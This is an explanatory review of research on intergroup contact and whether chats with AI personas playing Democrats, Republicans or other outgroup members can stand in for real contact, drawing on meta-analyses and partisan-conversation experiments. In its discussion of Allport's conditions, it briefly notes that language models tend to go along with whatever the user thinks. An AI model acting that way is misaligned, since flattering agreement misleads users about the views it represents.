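# Can conversations with simulated outgroup members substitute for real intergroup contact

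## The contact hypothesis and what a substitute would have to do

Intergroup contact is interaction between members of different social groups, such as Catholics and Protestants, citizens and immigrants, or Democrats and Republicans. Psychologists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century as a way to reduce prejudice, and supporters of desegregated schools, housing and workplaces have drawn on their research. The ingroup is the group a person belongs to, and an outgroup is a group the person sees as the other side. Most writers on the subject accept that good experiences with members of an outgroup tend to make people think better of it, though they disagree about how strong the evidence is.

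In practice, people avoid such meetings. Paolini, Harwood and colleagues (2018), in *Seeking and avoiding intergroup contact*, trace much of the avoidance to anxiety and a sense of threat, and some of it to habit, as when people who share a cafeteria or lecture theatre still tend to sit with their own group. They may prefer familiar company without disliking the other group. But the most prejudiced people also show the least interest in meeting the other group, so voluntary programmes tend to reach those who need them least. Organisers also have to bring both groups to the same place, find a language they share and often pay for a facilitator.

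A chatbot that plays a member of the outgroup removes most of these obstacles, because it is available at any hour and requires no volunteer from the other side. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, call this kind of conversation "synthetic contact". The more general term, simulated contact, covers any conversation with an AI system that plays or represents an outgroup member. Several experiments from 2026 test whether such conversations have similar effects to real contact, meaning interaction between actual members of different groups, in person or online.

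### Allport's four conditions

The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave the contact hypothesis its best-known form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He expected people who met to find that they had been wrong about each other and had interests in common. But he worried that contact could instead merely confirm the existing order between groups, as Paluck, Green and Green explain in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*. For example, a family that employs a cleaner from a minority has contact with that minority every week, but may only learn to associate it with cleaning. Allport therefore named four conditions under which contact should work, which Pettigrew (1998) reviews in *Intergroup Contact Theory*.

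The groups should have equal status in the situation, as pupils in the same class do, unlike a family and its cleaner. Researchers disagree about how much it matters if one group has lower status outside the situation. The groups should also have a common goal. A racially mixed sports team is the usual example, because its players all want to win and need each other to do it.

Cooperation means that the groups work toward the goal together, without competing. In the "jigsaw classroom", developed by the psychologist Elliot Aronson, each pupil in a small group learns one part of the lesson and teaches it to the others, so a pupil who ignores a classmate misses that part. Finally, authorities, law or custom should support the contact. A head teacher who sets up mixed project groups and openly backs them lets pupils know that nobody will punish them for being friendly.

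Later researchers kept adding conditions, such as a shared language, voluntary participation and a prosperous economy. Pettigrew objected that with enough conditions the hypothesis would rarely predict anything, and that many of them make contact work better without being necessary. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, concluded that Allport's original four conditions also help without being necessary.

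This helps the case for simulated contact, which meets the four conditions unevenly. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroupEnvoy* that a designer can build a common goal and institutional support into the task. Equal status and cooperation are harder to achieve, because people tend to treat software as a tool and language models tend to go along with whatever the user thinks (sycophancy), which makes them less like equal partners.

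### Three routes from contact to attitude

Allport's conditions specify when contact should work, but not how. In *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2008) examine the three explanations researchers have tested most often.

The oldest explanation of how contact reduces prejudice is that it corrects people's false beliefs about groups they seldom meet, which weakens the prejudice based on those beliefs. In the United States this idea inspired "Brotherhood Dinners" each February, where guests from different groups were supposed to learn how similar they were. But people are good at discounting facts that contradict a stereotype. Pettigrew cites an analysis by Rothbart and John, who concluded that such facts change a stereotype only if they clash starkly with it, appear often and in many situations, and come from people who seem typical of the group.

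Anxiety is the next candidate. Someone who fears giving offence or being rejected will avoid the other group or talk to its members stiffly, and will remain afraid. A few uneventful meetings can reduce that fear. *The Contact Space* (Harwood, 2010) distinguishes anxiety during an encounter from anxiety about future ones. Talking to a chatbot should cause little anxiety at the time, since nobody on the other side is forming an opinion, but that doesn't mean the next meeting with a person will feel any easier.

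The remaining way contact can work is through empathy and perspective taking, which means seeing a situation as the other person sees it and caring how it turns out for them. This happens most naturally in close friendships between members of different groups. A simulated persona has no life of its own to care about. But readers do feel for characters in novels, so a persona could still evoke empathy, though it would have to do so more as fiction does.

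Knowledge is the one of the three that a chatbot can supply most directly, and also the one where an inaccurate chatbot would do the most damage.

### How much of a real person remains

Researchers have long studied weaker or more distant kinds of contact for cases where groups cannot or will not meet. The table orders the main kinds by how much each involves an actual outgroup member.

| Form of contact | Who is on the other side | Can they answer? |
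|---|---|---|
| Face to face | An outgroup member in the same place | Yes, with voice, face and gesture |
| Online | An outgroup member using text, voice or video | Yes, usually with fewer cues |
| Observed | An outgroup member, real or fictional, whom the person watches or hears about | No |
| Imagined | Nobody; the person pictures a positive meeting | Only as the person imagines it |
| Simulated | A language model playing an outgroup member | Yes, but no member of the group writes the answer |

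Bond, Dixon and colleagues (2023) define several kinds of observed contact in *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution*. In extended contact, a person knows that people in their circle have contact with the outgroup. In vicarious contact, the person watches an ingroup member and an outgroup member interact. Parasocial contact is one-sided acquaintance through television, film or other media.

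Harwood sorts forms of contact by both how involved the self is and how rich the experience of the outgroup member is. Richness depends on the number of cues and the speed of the replies. Imagined contact involves the self closely but is low in richness, because it includes no real outgroup member. His scheme predates chatbots and does not quite fit them. A chat with a persona involves the self as much as any conversation does, and its replies come as fast as a stranger's text messages, so it would look much like online contact on both dimensions. It differs from online contact because a language model writes the replies instead of an outgroup member.

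Talking with a chatbot differs from imagined contact, in which a person has only their own ideas of the outgroup to work with, including their stereotypes. A chatbot's replies can surprise the person because they derive from text that a great many other people wrote, including members of the outgroup and people who despise it.

### Giving a language model a persona

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing and then adjust it to hold a helpful conversation. Whoever runs a chatbot can give it instructions before the conversation, usually in a "system prompt" that the user does not see, and the model's replies will fit those instructions. The identity they describe is the persona. Lira Luttges and colleagues began with a very short one, whose first line was "You are an american consumer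 who identifies as a democrat", with the party changed for the Republican version. The prompt asked for honest answers in ordinary speech and listed no political positions, so the opinions came from what the model had learned in training to associate with the party label.

Researchers can specify much more than that. A later prompt by the same team told the chatbot to present itself as a bot representing a partisan's views, acknowledge what is reasonable on the other side, and be warm where appropriate. Many real partisans would be less agreeable, so some of any effect may be due to the chatbot's manners and not its party. The experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) sets the chatbot's party and opinions separately. Hata and colleagues base the replies on a record of what outgroup members said in an earlier discussion.

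### The measures

Most of the political studies use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold or unfavourable) to 100 (warm or favourable). Affective polarization is how much warmer a person feels towards their own party than towards the other. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60. The gap falls to 50 if they raise the other party to 30, but also if they lower their own to 70. A smaller gap therefore does not always mean more warmth towards the other party. Lira Luttges and colleagues also note that their thermometer measures only warmth, and not social distance, beliefs about the other side's character or support for anti-democratic action.

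To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average in one condition − average in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores scatter around their average. Suppose people who talked to an outgroup chatbot rate the other party at 28 on average, people who talked to a chatbot about pets rate it at 24, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d is (28 − 24) / 20, or 0.2. With a standard deviation of 10, the same difference would give a d of 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On a bell-shaped distribution, a d of 0.2 puts about 58 per cent of the first group above the second group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the conversation had no effect. Much of the older contact literature reports correlations instead; a correlation of 0.2 corresponds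 to a d of roughly 0.4 when the two groups are the same size.

Lira Luttges and colleagues preregistered all five of their studies, which means they publicly recorded the design and main outcomes on the preregistration website AsPredicted before they knew the results. Without such a record, a team that measured ten outcomes could report only the one that changed.

### Five questions for any substitute

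Measuring how much contact reduces prejudice requires a comparison group and random assignment because, as Pettigrew explains, prejudiced people avoid contact. People with outgroup friends can therefore score as less prejudiced in a survey even if the friendships did not change their attitudes.

A large effect is of little use if it stops at the individual. A man may come to like his Muslim neighbour without thinking any differently of Muslims. Generalisation is the spread of a changed attitude from the individual to the whole outgroup, and it is more likely when the individual seems typical and the person has the group membership in mind. But thinking about group membership also brings out stereotypes and anxiety, as Harwood describes. Hata and colleagues want an AI representative to seem typical of its group, to include enough personal detail to come across as an individual, and to make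 statements that can be traced back to real members of the group. These aims are in tension. With chatbots, generalisation may also fail if people credit a pleasant conversation to the software and not to the group.

A substitute's effects would also have to last. A rating that people give a minute after a friendly chat may reflect their mood, or their guess at what the researchers hope to see. Paluck, Green and Green's review includes only experiments that measured outcomes at least one day after the contact began, which they regard as a minimum. A school or a city council would want to know whether the effects last for months.

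Behaviour is harder to measure than attitudes and matters more. People who say they would be happy to meet a member of the other group are expressing an intention, which is closer to action than a warm rating but doesn't require them to do anything. Better evidence would be whether they accept a real invitation, choose a different seat or treat a job applicant differently.

The last question concerns the people portrayed, who are easily overlooked because they are not in the experiment. In a real meeting, the outgroup member decides what to say and can object to a misunderstanding. Even so, the benefits may be unequal. McKeown, Vezzali and Stathi (2025), in *Understanding and harnessing intergroup contact in educational contexts*, caution that members of a disadvantaged group may be less likely to act to improve their position after friendly contact. Simulated contact removes the group from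 the conversation. This spares its members the tiring work of answering hostile or ignorant questions, but it also means none of them is there to object to a caricature that exaggerates what people think typical of the group or erases the differences within it.

### Replacement or step

How well a substitute has to do on these questions depends on its purpose. Bond and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes treat indirect contact as valuable in its own right, but more often as a "stepping stone" to meetings in person. Harwood describes a gradual version of the stepping-stone approach, in which two people start with text, move on to audio and video, and finally meet. Hata and colleagues also want their agent to prepare people for direct contact.

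A replacement has to compare well with real contact on all five questions, including the one about the people portrayed. For those who would otherwise never meet the other side, though, the fair comparison is with no contact at all, and a modest effect may be worth having. A step toward real contact only has to make a later meeting more likely or help it go better, but it requires an actual meeting to lead to and someone from the other group willing to attend.

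The same finding can count differently depending on whether simulated conversation is meant to replace real contact or lead to it. Warmth that fades within a week would make it a poor replacement, but might be enough if the real meeting takes place the next day. If someone enjoys talking to the chatbot so much that they see no further need to meet anyone, they have gained something from it, but it has failed as a step toward real contact.

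## What contact between real people achieves

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Several meta-analyses have estimated how much intergroup contact reduces prejudice, and their results range from 0.08 to 0.43 standard deviations. It matters which estimate is closer to the truth, because a chatbot that reduced prejudice by 0.2 standard deviations would have less than half the effect of real contact under the highest estimate but more than twice the effect under the lowest.

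### From 0.43 to 0.08

The high figure comes from *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, in which Pettigrew and Tropp pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21, meaning that people with more contact tended to be somewhat less prejudiced. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) converts this to 0.43 standard deviations.

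But surveys and field research made up 71 per cent of these studies, and true experiments only 5 per cent. The correlation could therefore partly reflect prejudiced people avoiding contact. Pettigrew and Tropp compared studies in which people could choose whether to have contact and studies in which they could not. The correlation was stronger where people had no choice (−0.28, against −0.22 where they did), which is the opposite of what avoidance alone would produce.

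In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, Paluck, Green and Green found 27 randomised experiments that measured outcomes after a delay. The average effect was 0.39, and 24 of 27 comparisons pointed toward less prejudice. However, larger experiments had smaller effects. When the reviewers extended this trend to an experiment of infinite size, the predicted effect was about zero, with a very wide margin of error (−0.46 to 0.43). Three of the experiments had a pre-analysis plan, which sets out in advance how researchers will analyse their data, and their average effect was 0.016, against 0.451 for the others. Three experiments are too few to show that contact does nothing, but such a large difference casts doubt on the results of the other experiments.

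Publication bias could produce such a gap. Journals prefer statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce, and researchers often leave the others unpublished. The bias is largest in small studies. Suppose that contact really reduces prejudice by 0.1 and many teams test it with 50 people in each condition. With groups that small, chance often shifts the result by 0.2 in either direction, and a team needs an effect of about 0.4 to reach significance. About one team in fourteen would get there by luck. If only those teams publish, the published effects will be at least four times the true one. With 1,000 people in each condition, an effect of 0.09 is enough for significance, so the published results lie much closer to the truth.

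Selective reporting, which preregistration is meant to prevent, has a similar effect within a single study. Researchers can choose among different outcomes, control variables and rules for excluding participants, often without intent to mislead. This tends to produce a cluster of results just past the significance threshold.

Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, found signs of both problems in 61 papers on randomised face-to-face contact. The average effect was 0.29, but only 0.15 in the preregistered experiments. Clochard corrected the overall average in two ways. Estimating what a perfectly precise study would find gave 0.24, and reconstructing the average without the significant positive results, which selective reporting could have produced, gave 0.17. An earlier version of the paper, covering 44 papers, found an average of 0.22 overall and about 0.13 in preregistered experiments,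 so the numbers depend somewhat on which papers and outcomes a reviewer includes. Clochard still concludes that contact works, and notes that only 8 of 209 measures showed a significant negative effect.

Lowe searched the registries where researchers record their plans, rather than journals. Of 2,483 preregistrations, 53 described suitable experiments, and Lowe found results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Lowe used only the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as primary. Contact alone reduced prejudice by 0.08, based on comparisons where only the teammates differed, such as a mixed sports team against a team from one group. The effect was 0.13 when contact was combined with something else, such as job training, and the comparison group received nothing. The results did not cluster at the significance threshold, and the less precise experiments did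 not have larger effects.

| Review | What it pooled | Average effect | Preregistered experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | None |
| *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* | 27 randomised experiments with delayed outcomes | 0.39 | 0.016 (three with pre-analysis plans) |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomised face-to-face contact | 0.29 | 0.15 |
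| Lowe | 41 preregistered experiments, face to face or online | Not applicable | 0.08 alone, 0.13 bundled |

Lowe's figure is lower than Clochard's partly because their rules about outcomes differ. For the 13 experiments included in both Lowe and the earlier version of Clochard, Lowe's rule gave an average of 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12.

If half of a group would agree to work with someone from the other side, an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations would raise that share from 50 to 54 per cent. On a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the same effect would be 1.6 degrees. Effects vary a good deal between programmes, and Lowe expects about three in four future programmes to have a positive effect. The average effect may still be enough to justify a cheap programme, and Lowe doubts that other ways of reducing prejudice would do better under equally strict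 rules.

In Lowe's collection, the median experiment provided one hour of contact, and half of the programmes introduced participants to only one outgroup member. A conversation with a chatbot is therefore closer to the typical contact experiment than the example of a year with a roommate would suggest.

### Good conditions, small effects

Lowe also looked at the 14 face-to-face experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions (equal status, common goals, cooperation and official support). Their effects were slightly smaller than average. In Hungarian schools, researchers randomised the seating chart so that pupils spent several hundred hours beside a classmate from another ethnic group. They detected no effect on discrimination or friendship, even with more than two thousand pupils. Norwegian recruits who shared a room with ethnic minority soldiers for eight weeks of boot camp came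 to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

Experiments that deliberately vary one of Allport's conditions give his theory more support. Lowe randomly assigned Indian men to cricket teams and opponents. Playing alongside men of other castes improved behaviour toward them, but playing against them did not. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues paired supporters of rival parties for a ten-minute task, telling some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally and others that only one partner's would. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but only the equal version had a lasting effect.

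The conditions probably help, but meeting them all does not guarantee a large effect, and neither does giving a user and a chatbot a shared task. The Mexican result is less encouraging for simulation, because equal status is hard to achieve with a chatbot.

### From the people met to the whole group

Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact improved attitudes to the whole outgroup almost as much as attitudes to the people met (correlations of −0.21 and −0.23). Lowe, however, compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that effects on the whole outgroup were 0.14 to 0.2 smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. This gap is large relative to the average effect of 0.08, although only a dozen experiments measured both kinds of outcome. Clochard also found a smaller effect on the whole outgroup, but the difference was slight.

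*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) tested contact between the two groups in amateur football leagues in northern Iraq. In 2014 the Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two cities and told them that each would receive three extra players, who might not be Christian. A random half of the teams received Muslims, all of whom had also fled the Islamic State, and the others received more Christians. The leagues lasted two months and met Allport's conditions about as well as a field experiment can, because teammates needed each other to win and local Christian organisations backed the project.

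Mousa then measured the Christian players' behavior on and off the field. Those with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would not mind joining a mixed team the next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, and six months later they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims every week. Some of their teams had also recruited new Muslim players.

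Mousa detected no effect on players' behaviour away from the pitch. Players with Muslim teammates were no more likely to come to a mixed neighbourhood dinner, or to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car. They were also no more likely to give their $1 survey payment to a charity that served both groups instead of a Christian one. They felt no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslim civilians as much as before. However, their agreement that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary rose by 0.43 standard deviations on an index of national unity. With between 183 and 459 players, depending on the outcome, the experiment could have missed small effects, but the contrast with the 49-point change in training is unlikely to be due to chance.

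Mousa suggests several reasons why playing football with Muslims did little to change how Christians behaved toward Muslim strangers. Driving to Mosul takes more time, fuel and courage than voting for an opposing player. War may also have left a distrust that two months of football could not undo, and contact tends to have less effect on members of threatened minorities, such as Iraq's Christians. Tolerance of Muslim strangers did improve on mixed teams that reached the final, so an unusually happy experience may have wider effects.

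Another possibility is that one person, or even three, is too few to represent a group. In India, Chakraborty and colleagues had Hindus work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with the same person created stronger social and economic ties, but only working with several changed beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither changed behaviour toward Muslims in general. Simulation may have an advantage here, since a chatbot can play a new outgroup member every day at almost no extra cost. However, it would have to portray them as different people, and users would have to believe that the differences between them reflect real differences within the group.

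### Whether the change lasts and reaches behaviour

The evidence on how long the effects of contact last is mixed. Clochard found no sign that they fade with time, but warns that researchers may run follow-ups mainly when the first results look good. Friendships formed at two-week camps for Hindu and Muslim boys in India were still intact a year later. By contrast, men in the Norwegian army who had shared rooms with women held more egalitarian attitudes afterwards, but not six months later.

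Reviewers disagree about whether contact affects behaviour more or less than it affects survey answers. Lowe finds effects almost 0.1 smaller on outcomes with something at stake, such as real money or an observed action, than on survey answers. One reason could be that participants give the survey answers they think researchers want. Clochard, using a different set of papers and different categories, finds slightly larger effects on experimental games and real-world actions than on surveys. Until someone reconciles these results, a warmer rating after contact is weak evidence of changed behaviour, whether the contact was with a bot or a person.

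### Contact online

Online contact is the nearest real equivalent of talking to a chatbot. Seven of Lowe's 41 experiments took place online, and their effects were about 0.25 larger than those of the face-to-face experiments, even after Lowe adjusted for how long the contact lasted and when researchers measured the outcome. Six of the seven used only text messages.

Lowe offers three possible explanations for the online advantage. People may feel less anxious online, which would be encouraging for simulated contact. The online studies may also have been better run, with participants who paid more attention to the conversation and to the questions afterwards. Or participants in an artificial online setting may guess the purpose of the study more easily and answer accordingly, in which case part of the advantage is not real. The experiments also covered different topics, since six of the seven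 online ones brought together supporters of opposing parties, while most of the face-to-face ones dealt with ethnicity, religion or migration. Party hostility may be easier to reduce. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to meet online or in person could separate these possibilities, and Lowe calls for one.

A chatbot that reduces party hostility by 0.2 in a survey straight after a short text chat has not necessarily worked better than Mousa's football league, even though 0.2 is more than twice Lowe's average. Most of the 41 experiments measured outcomes after a delay, and few concerned political parties. Text conversations between real partisans are a closer comparison. In one, by Rossiter and Carlson, hostility toward the other party was still 0.36 lower after three days.

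In a broader meta-analysis, *Does Digital Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?*, Pereira da Costa, Bierwiaczonek and Bianchi (2024) pooled 88 samples with 9,385 people and found a smaller effect for digital contact, 0.25 (in Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d). They included correlational studies as well as experiments, so some of this effect may again reflect who seeks contact. Direct digital contact had a larger effect than indirect forms. Communicating with other people through a computer also had a larger effect than interacting with software-controlled game characters (non-player characters) or taking on an outgroup member's body in a virtual world (embodiment).

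Non-player characters are the closest thing in that review to simulated outgroup members, and their weaker results are a reason for caution. But most of them follow a script and cannot answer an unexpected question, so it is unclear how much of the gap a language model would close.

### Everyday contact, good and bad

Experiments arrange polite meetings, but most contact between groups happens outside experiments. Bond and colleagues surveyed 1,030 Black and White adults in Britain and 1,014 Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. They asked how often people had good and bad contact with the other group, face to face or online, directly or as onlookers (vicarious contact).

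Good face-to-face contact was the most common kind, and in Britain it had the strongest link with lower prejudice. The correlation was −0.37 among Black respondents and −0.32 among White respondents, compared with −0.27 and −0.26 for good direct contact online, and −0.26 and −0.31 for good contact between others that people saw in person. Online contact also predicted prejudice among people with similar amounts of face-to-face contact, so face-to-face contact does not fully explain the link. In Northern Ireland, 249 people answered again about 100 days later. Face-to-face contact at the start predicted their later prejudice no better than online contact did, though a moderate difference could have gone undetected in such a small sample.

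These surveys measured something different from Lowe's online experiments, so they don't directly contradict Lowe's finding that online contact works better. The experiments matched strangers for a structured conversation, while Bond and colleagues asked about whatever happened to people on the internet, including insults. The surveys also relied on self-reports and could not rule out that tolerant people seek more contact.

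Psychologists have studied negative contact much less than positive contact, and they still disagree about whether one bad encounter outweighs one good one. Most surveys find that bad encounters are rarer, but Bond and colleagues found that people had bad contact online about as often as face to face, and that Catholics in Northern Ireland had it more often online. When the researchers considered all kinds of contact together, Black respondents' bad experiences online were linked to greater prejudice against White people, but their bad experiences face to face were not. One explanation is that anonymity allows harsher abuse. White respondents who had watched hostile exchanges online were slightly less prejudiced, perhaps because they sympathised with the Black people they saw mistreated.

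Contact programmes can also backfire. Lowe describes a 12-week course for Lebanese and Syrian teenagers in which mixed classes reduced prejudice but made participants five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The drop came from the Lebanese, the dominant group. They may have felt they had already had enough contact, and an always-available chatbot could produce the same feeling.

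Simulated contact can protect people from hostility, since a designer can instruct a persona to stay civil. This benefits people whose bad experiences have put them off the other group, but it could also teach them to expect courtesy that their next real conversation may not provide.

### Friendlier relations and unequal ones

Success so far has been measured as a reduction in prejudice. Critics of the contact hypothesis, among them the psychologists John Dixon and Tamar Saguy, object that disadvantaged groups may have a greater need for equal treatment, which they have often won through collective action such as protests, strikes and campaigns. People join these when they see their group's position as unfair and believe that the other side will not correct it without pressure. Friendly contact draws attention to what the groups share and encourages trust, so it could weaken the motive to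 press for change while leaving the inequality in place.

In 2009, Saguy and colleagues studied groups with unequal power over a reward. After a conversation about what they had in common, the weaker group expected the stronger one to share fairly. But the stronger group kept as much for itself as it did after a conversation about their differences.

Defenders of contact reply that, outside the laboratory, it does little to keep disadvantaged groups from seeing or opposing injustice. In 2023, Nils Reimer and Nikhil Sengupta pooled studies of these groups and found that people with more contact were, on average, slightly less inclined to see injustice or act against it. The link disappeared once they accounted for negative contact. People whom the other group has treated badly have more reason to protest and also tend to report fewer friendly encounters, so friendly contact may not be what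 holds others back. Contact can also win allies in the advantaged group, and friendly conversations can address inequality.

The objection applies more to some kinds of simulated contact than to others. It matters little between two political parties of similar strength. When majority users talk to a minority persona, no member of the minority takes part, so the conversation cannot directly reduce the minority's wish to protest. But if the persona is agreeable and never raises a grievance, those users could come to think the minority is content. When members of a minority talk to a friendly majority persona, the situation is closer to Saguy's experiment, because they could not learn from the persona's fairness how the actual majority will behave.

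## Democrats and Republicans in conversation with each other

In several of the chatbot experiments, the software plays a Democrat or a Republican. The natural comparison is a conversation between a real Democrat and a real Republican, which political scientists and economists have studied in a number of randomised experiments. Strangers from opposing parties usually feel warmer towards the other side afterwards. Results differ on how long the warmth lasts and which topics produce it, and many people would pay to avoid the conversation.

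### Ten minutes about a perfect day

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired opposing partisans on video calls. For their first study they recruited people through websites that pay for survey answers. The advertisement offered a survey with a video call and did not mention politics. At a set time each participant clicked a link, and software connected them with a waiting supporter of the other party and asked the pair to discuss "What does the 'perfect day' look like to you?" Psychologists had already used this question to make strangers feel close quickly. The researchers asked each pair to talk for about ten minutes, without a moderator or advice.

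Every pair consisted of one Democrat and one Republican. Just before the call, the website told 260 participants that their partner felt closer to the other party. The other 218 had the same kind of call without learning this. The comparison therefore measures the added effect of knowing that a pleasant stranger belongs to the other party, and excludes any benefit of the pleasant conversation itself.

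Participants who knew their partner supported the other party rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations and about four times Lowe's average for contact alone. They were also more likely to think those voters respected people like them. Their ratings of their own party did not change. Santoro and Broockman compare the gain to more than two decades of growth in American affective polarization. But when they surveyed participants again about three months later, the difference between the conditions was −0.02, and the gain in perceived respect had also disappeared.

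The researchers also tested whether warmer feelings would make people better democratic citizens, as many advocates of such conversations hope. For example, they asked participants to choose between a candidate of their own party who disagreed with them on guns and abortion and a candidate of the other party who agreed. They also asked whether participants would vote for politicians who violate democratic norms, and offered them a newsletter with news from both sides. None of the nine such outcomes improved reliably. One likely reason is that participants felt warmer towards the other party's voters but not reliably towards its politicians.

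### Why the topic mattered

In a second study, with 338 people recruited through Facebook advertisements, Santoro and Broockman kept both versions of the perfect-day call and added two political ones. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the opposing one. The perfect-day conversation again raised warmth, by 0.41. Neither political conversation had a detectable effect, and together they produced significantly less warmth than the perfect-day conversation.

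The researchers found no evidence that the conditions differed in how nervous, tense, worried, threatened or anxious people felt during the call, although reducing anxiety is thought to be one of the main ways contact works. People who had explained the merits of their own party felt much less listened to (−0.67). People who had criticised the other party talked for about 18 minutes, compared with about 14 in the other conditions, and came away thinking that talking across party lines was more important. In many of the recordings, they agreed with their partner's complaints about their own party. Their warmth rose by 0.15, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

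Feeling politically threatened may reduce the benefits of cross-party conversation less than one would expect. Rossiter and Carlson (2022), in *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, ran an experiment just after Joe Biden's inauguration, when 85 per cent of the Republicans in their sample said they felt like losers in politics. Pairs discussed the 2020 election by text for eight minutes, while a control group wrote a short essay about it alone. Conversation raised warmth towards the other party by 6.2 degrees, and the effect was still 4.5 degrees three days later. The researchers had expected Republicans to benefit less than Democrats, but found no evidence that they did.

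The two experiments had different controls, which may explain why this result and Santoro and Broockman's appear to conflict. Rossiter and Carlson's control group wrote essays alone, so the 6 degrees include whatever a civil exchange with a stranger contributes. Santoro and Broockman compared their political calls with another friendly call.

Other experiments also make it hard to conclude that politics is the wrong subject. In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform* (Combs, Tierney and colleagues, 2023), opposing partisans exchanged anonymous text messages about immigration or gun control for up to a week. Several days later, their attitudes were measured in what appeared to be an unrelated health survey. On an index combining feelings about the parties with views on the issue, they were 0.22 less polarized than people who had written an essay,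 although the change in feelings alone was not statistically significant. Participants with more civil partners moderated more. *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations* reports a large experiment that varied how political the topics were and how much the partners disagreed. Some topics worked better than others, but neither factor explained the difference.

The safest reading of the perfect-day result is only that ordinary people left alone to praise their own parties to each other do not feel heard and do not like each other's side any better afterward. A chatbot instructed to listen and concede good points might avoid this problem, but so might a human given the same instructions.

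The anxiety result also covers only people who agreed to a video call with a stranger and went through with it, so Santoro and Broockman's data leave out anyone too anxious to take part.

### The people who stay away

Americans expect these conversations to go worse than they do. In *Talking Across the Aisle*, Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi (2026) had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy-relevant facts on video. Participants preferred to talk to their own side because they expected opponents to be less pleasant and less informative. But they enjoyed talking to opponents as much as to allies, according to Tripodi in *Bridging the divide*. Affective polarization fell and was still lower three months later, in a survey whose link to the experiment was disguised. This effect lasted longer than the one Santoro and Broockman found. Participants were still reluctant to trust what opponents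 knew, so they learned less from them than they could have.

The most detailed study of avoidance comes from Brazil. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) recruited more than 5,000 people through advertisements for a study of "Life in Brazil". They measured avoidance by the lowest sum each participant would accept for a 30-minute political conversation with someone from the other side, which the researchers found by adjusting the sum over a series of choices. Participants could be assigned to the conversation only if their lowest sum was no higher than the researchers' offer, and they received the offer, not the sum they had named. Someone who exaggerated their reluctance therefore risked missing a deal they would have accepted, and someone who understated it risked having to talk for too little.

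Participants wanted an average of 45 reais (about $8) to have a political conversation with an opponent, more than twice the median hourly wage in the sample and twice what they wanted for one with their own side. Blattner and Rasocha subtracted the price for an ally from the price for an opponent, so that a general dislike of talking politics would not count as avoidance, and combined the result with a question about interest in such conversations in daily life. Participants also predicted how the conversations would go, with a bonus for accuracy. About 63 per cent expected a political conversation with an opponent to end in a hostile confrontation, against 9 per cent for one with an ally.

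The most hostile people were also the most pessimistic about contact and the most inclined to avoid it. Blattner and Rasocha call this a "segregation trap," in which hostile partisans avoid contact because they expect it to go badly, and so never find out whether they were right. If they were right, staying apart would be sensible, and pushing them into contact could make matters worse.

The researchers offered participants 104 reais, roughly twice the daily minimum wage, to talk with a political opponent, and about 80 per cent were willing. Of those, they randomly assigned 848 people to a video call with an opponent and most of the others to watch a video about cooking or travel. Callers first read a profile of their partner that included eight of the partner's political opinions, then talked about policy without a moderator. Nine in ten stayed for the required half hour, and more than four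 in ten talked for over an hour.

The gap between people's feelings towards their own side and the other side shrank by 0.4 standard deviations. In a test with real money, participants chose whether a cash transfer should go to a well-off household on their own side or a poor household on the other. The share preferring the well-off household fell from 11 to 4 per cent. Both effects were still statistically significant three months later, though the effect on feelings had shrunk considerably, while the effect on the money decision had held up better.

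Contact reduced hostility more than twice as much among people with above-median hostility at the start as among the rest, and over 50 per cent more among the more avoidant half. If anything, these people rated their conversations slightly worse, and they liked their partners less. But they had expected something much worse, so the experience corrected their beliefs by more. People matched with a hostile opponent became, if anything, less hostile themselves. Afterwards, 81 per cent of callers said they would like to meet their partner again, and the more avoidant half showed more interest in political conversations with opponents outside the experiment.

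The experiment could not show how conversation would affect the fifth of participants who wanted more money than was offered, because none of them took part in a conversation. The sample was also more educated than the population, with 62 per cent holding a university degree, compared with 25 per cent of Brazilian adults. Even so, the experiment gives strong reason to worry about programmes that rely on volunteers. Blattner and Rasocha calculate that, at any budget, paying participants a modest amount reduces more hostility per real spent than relying on volunteers.

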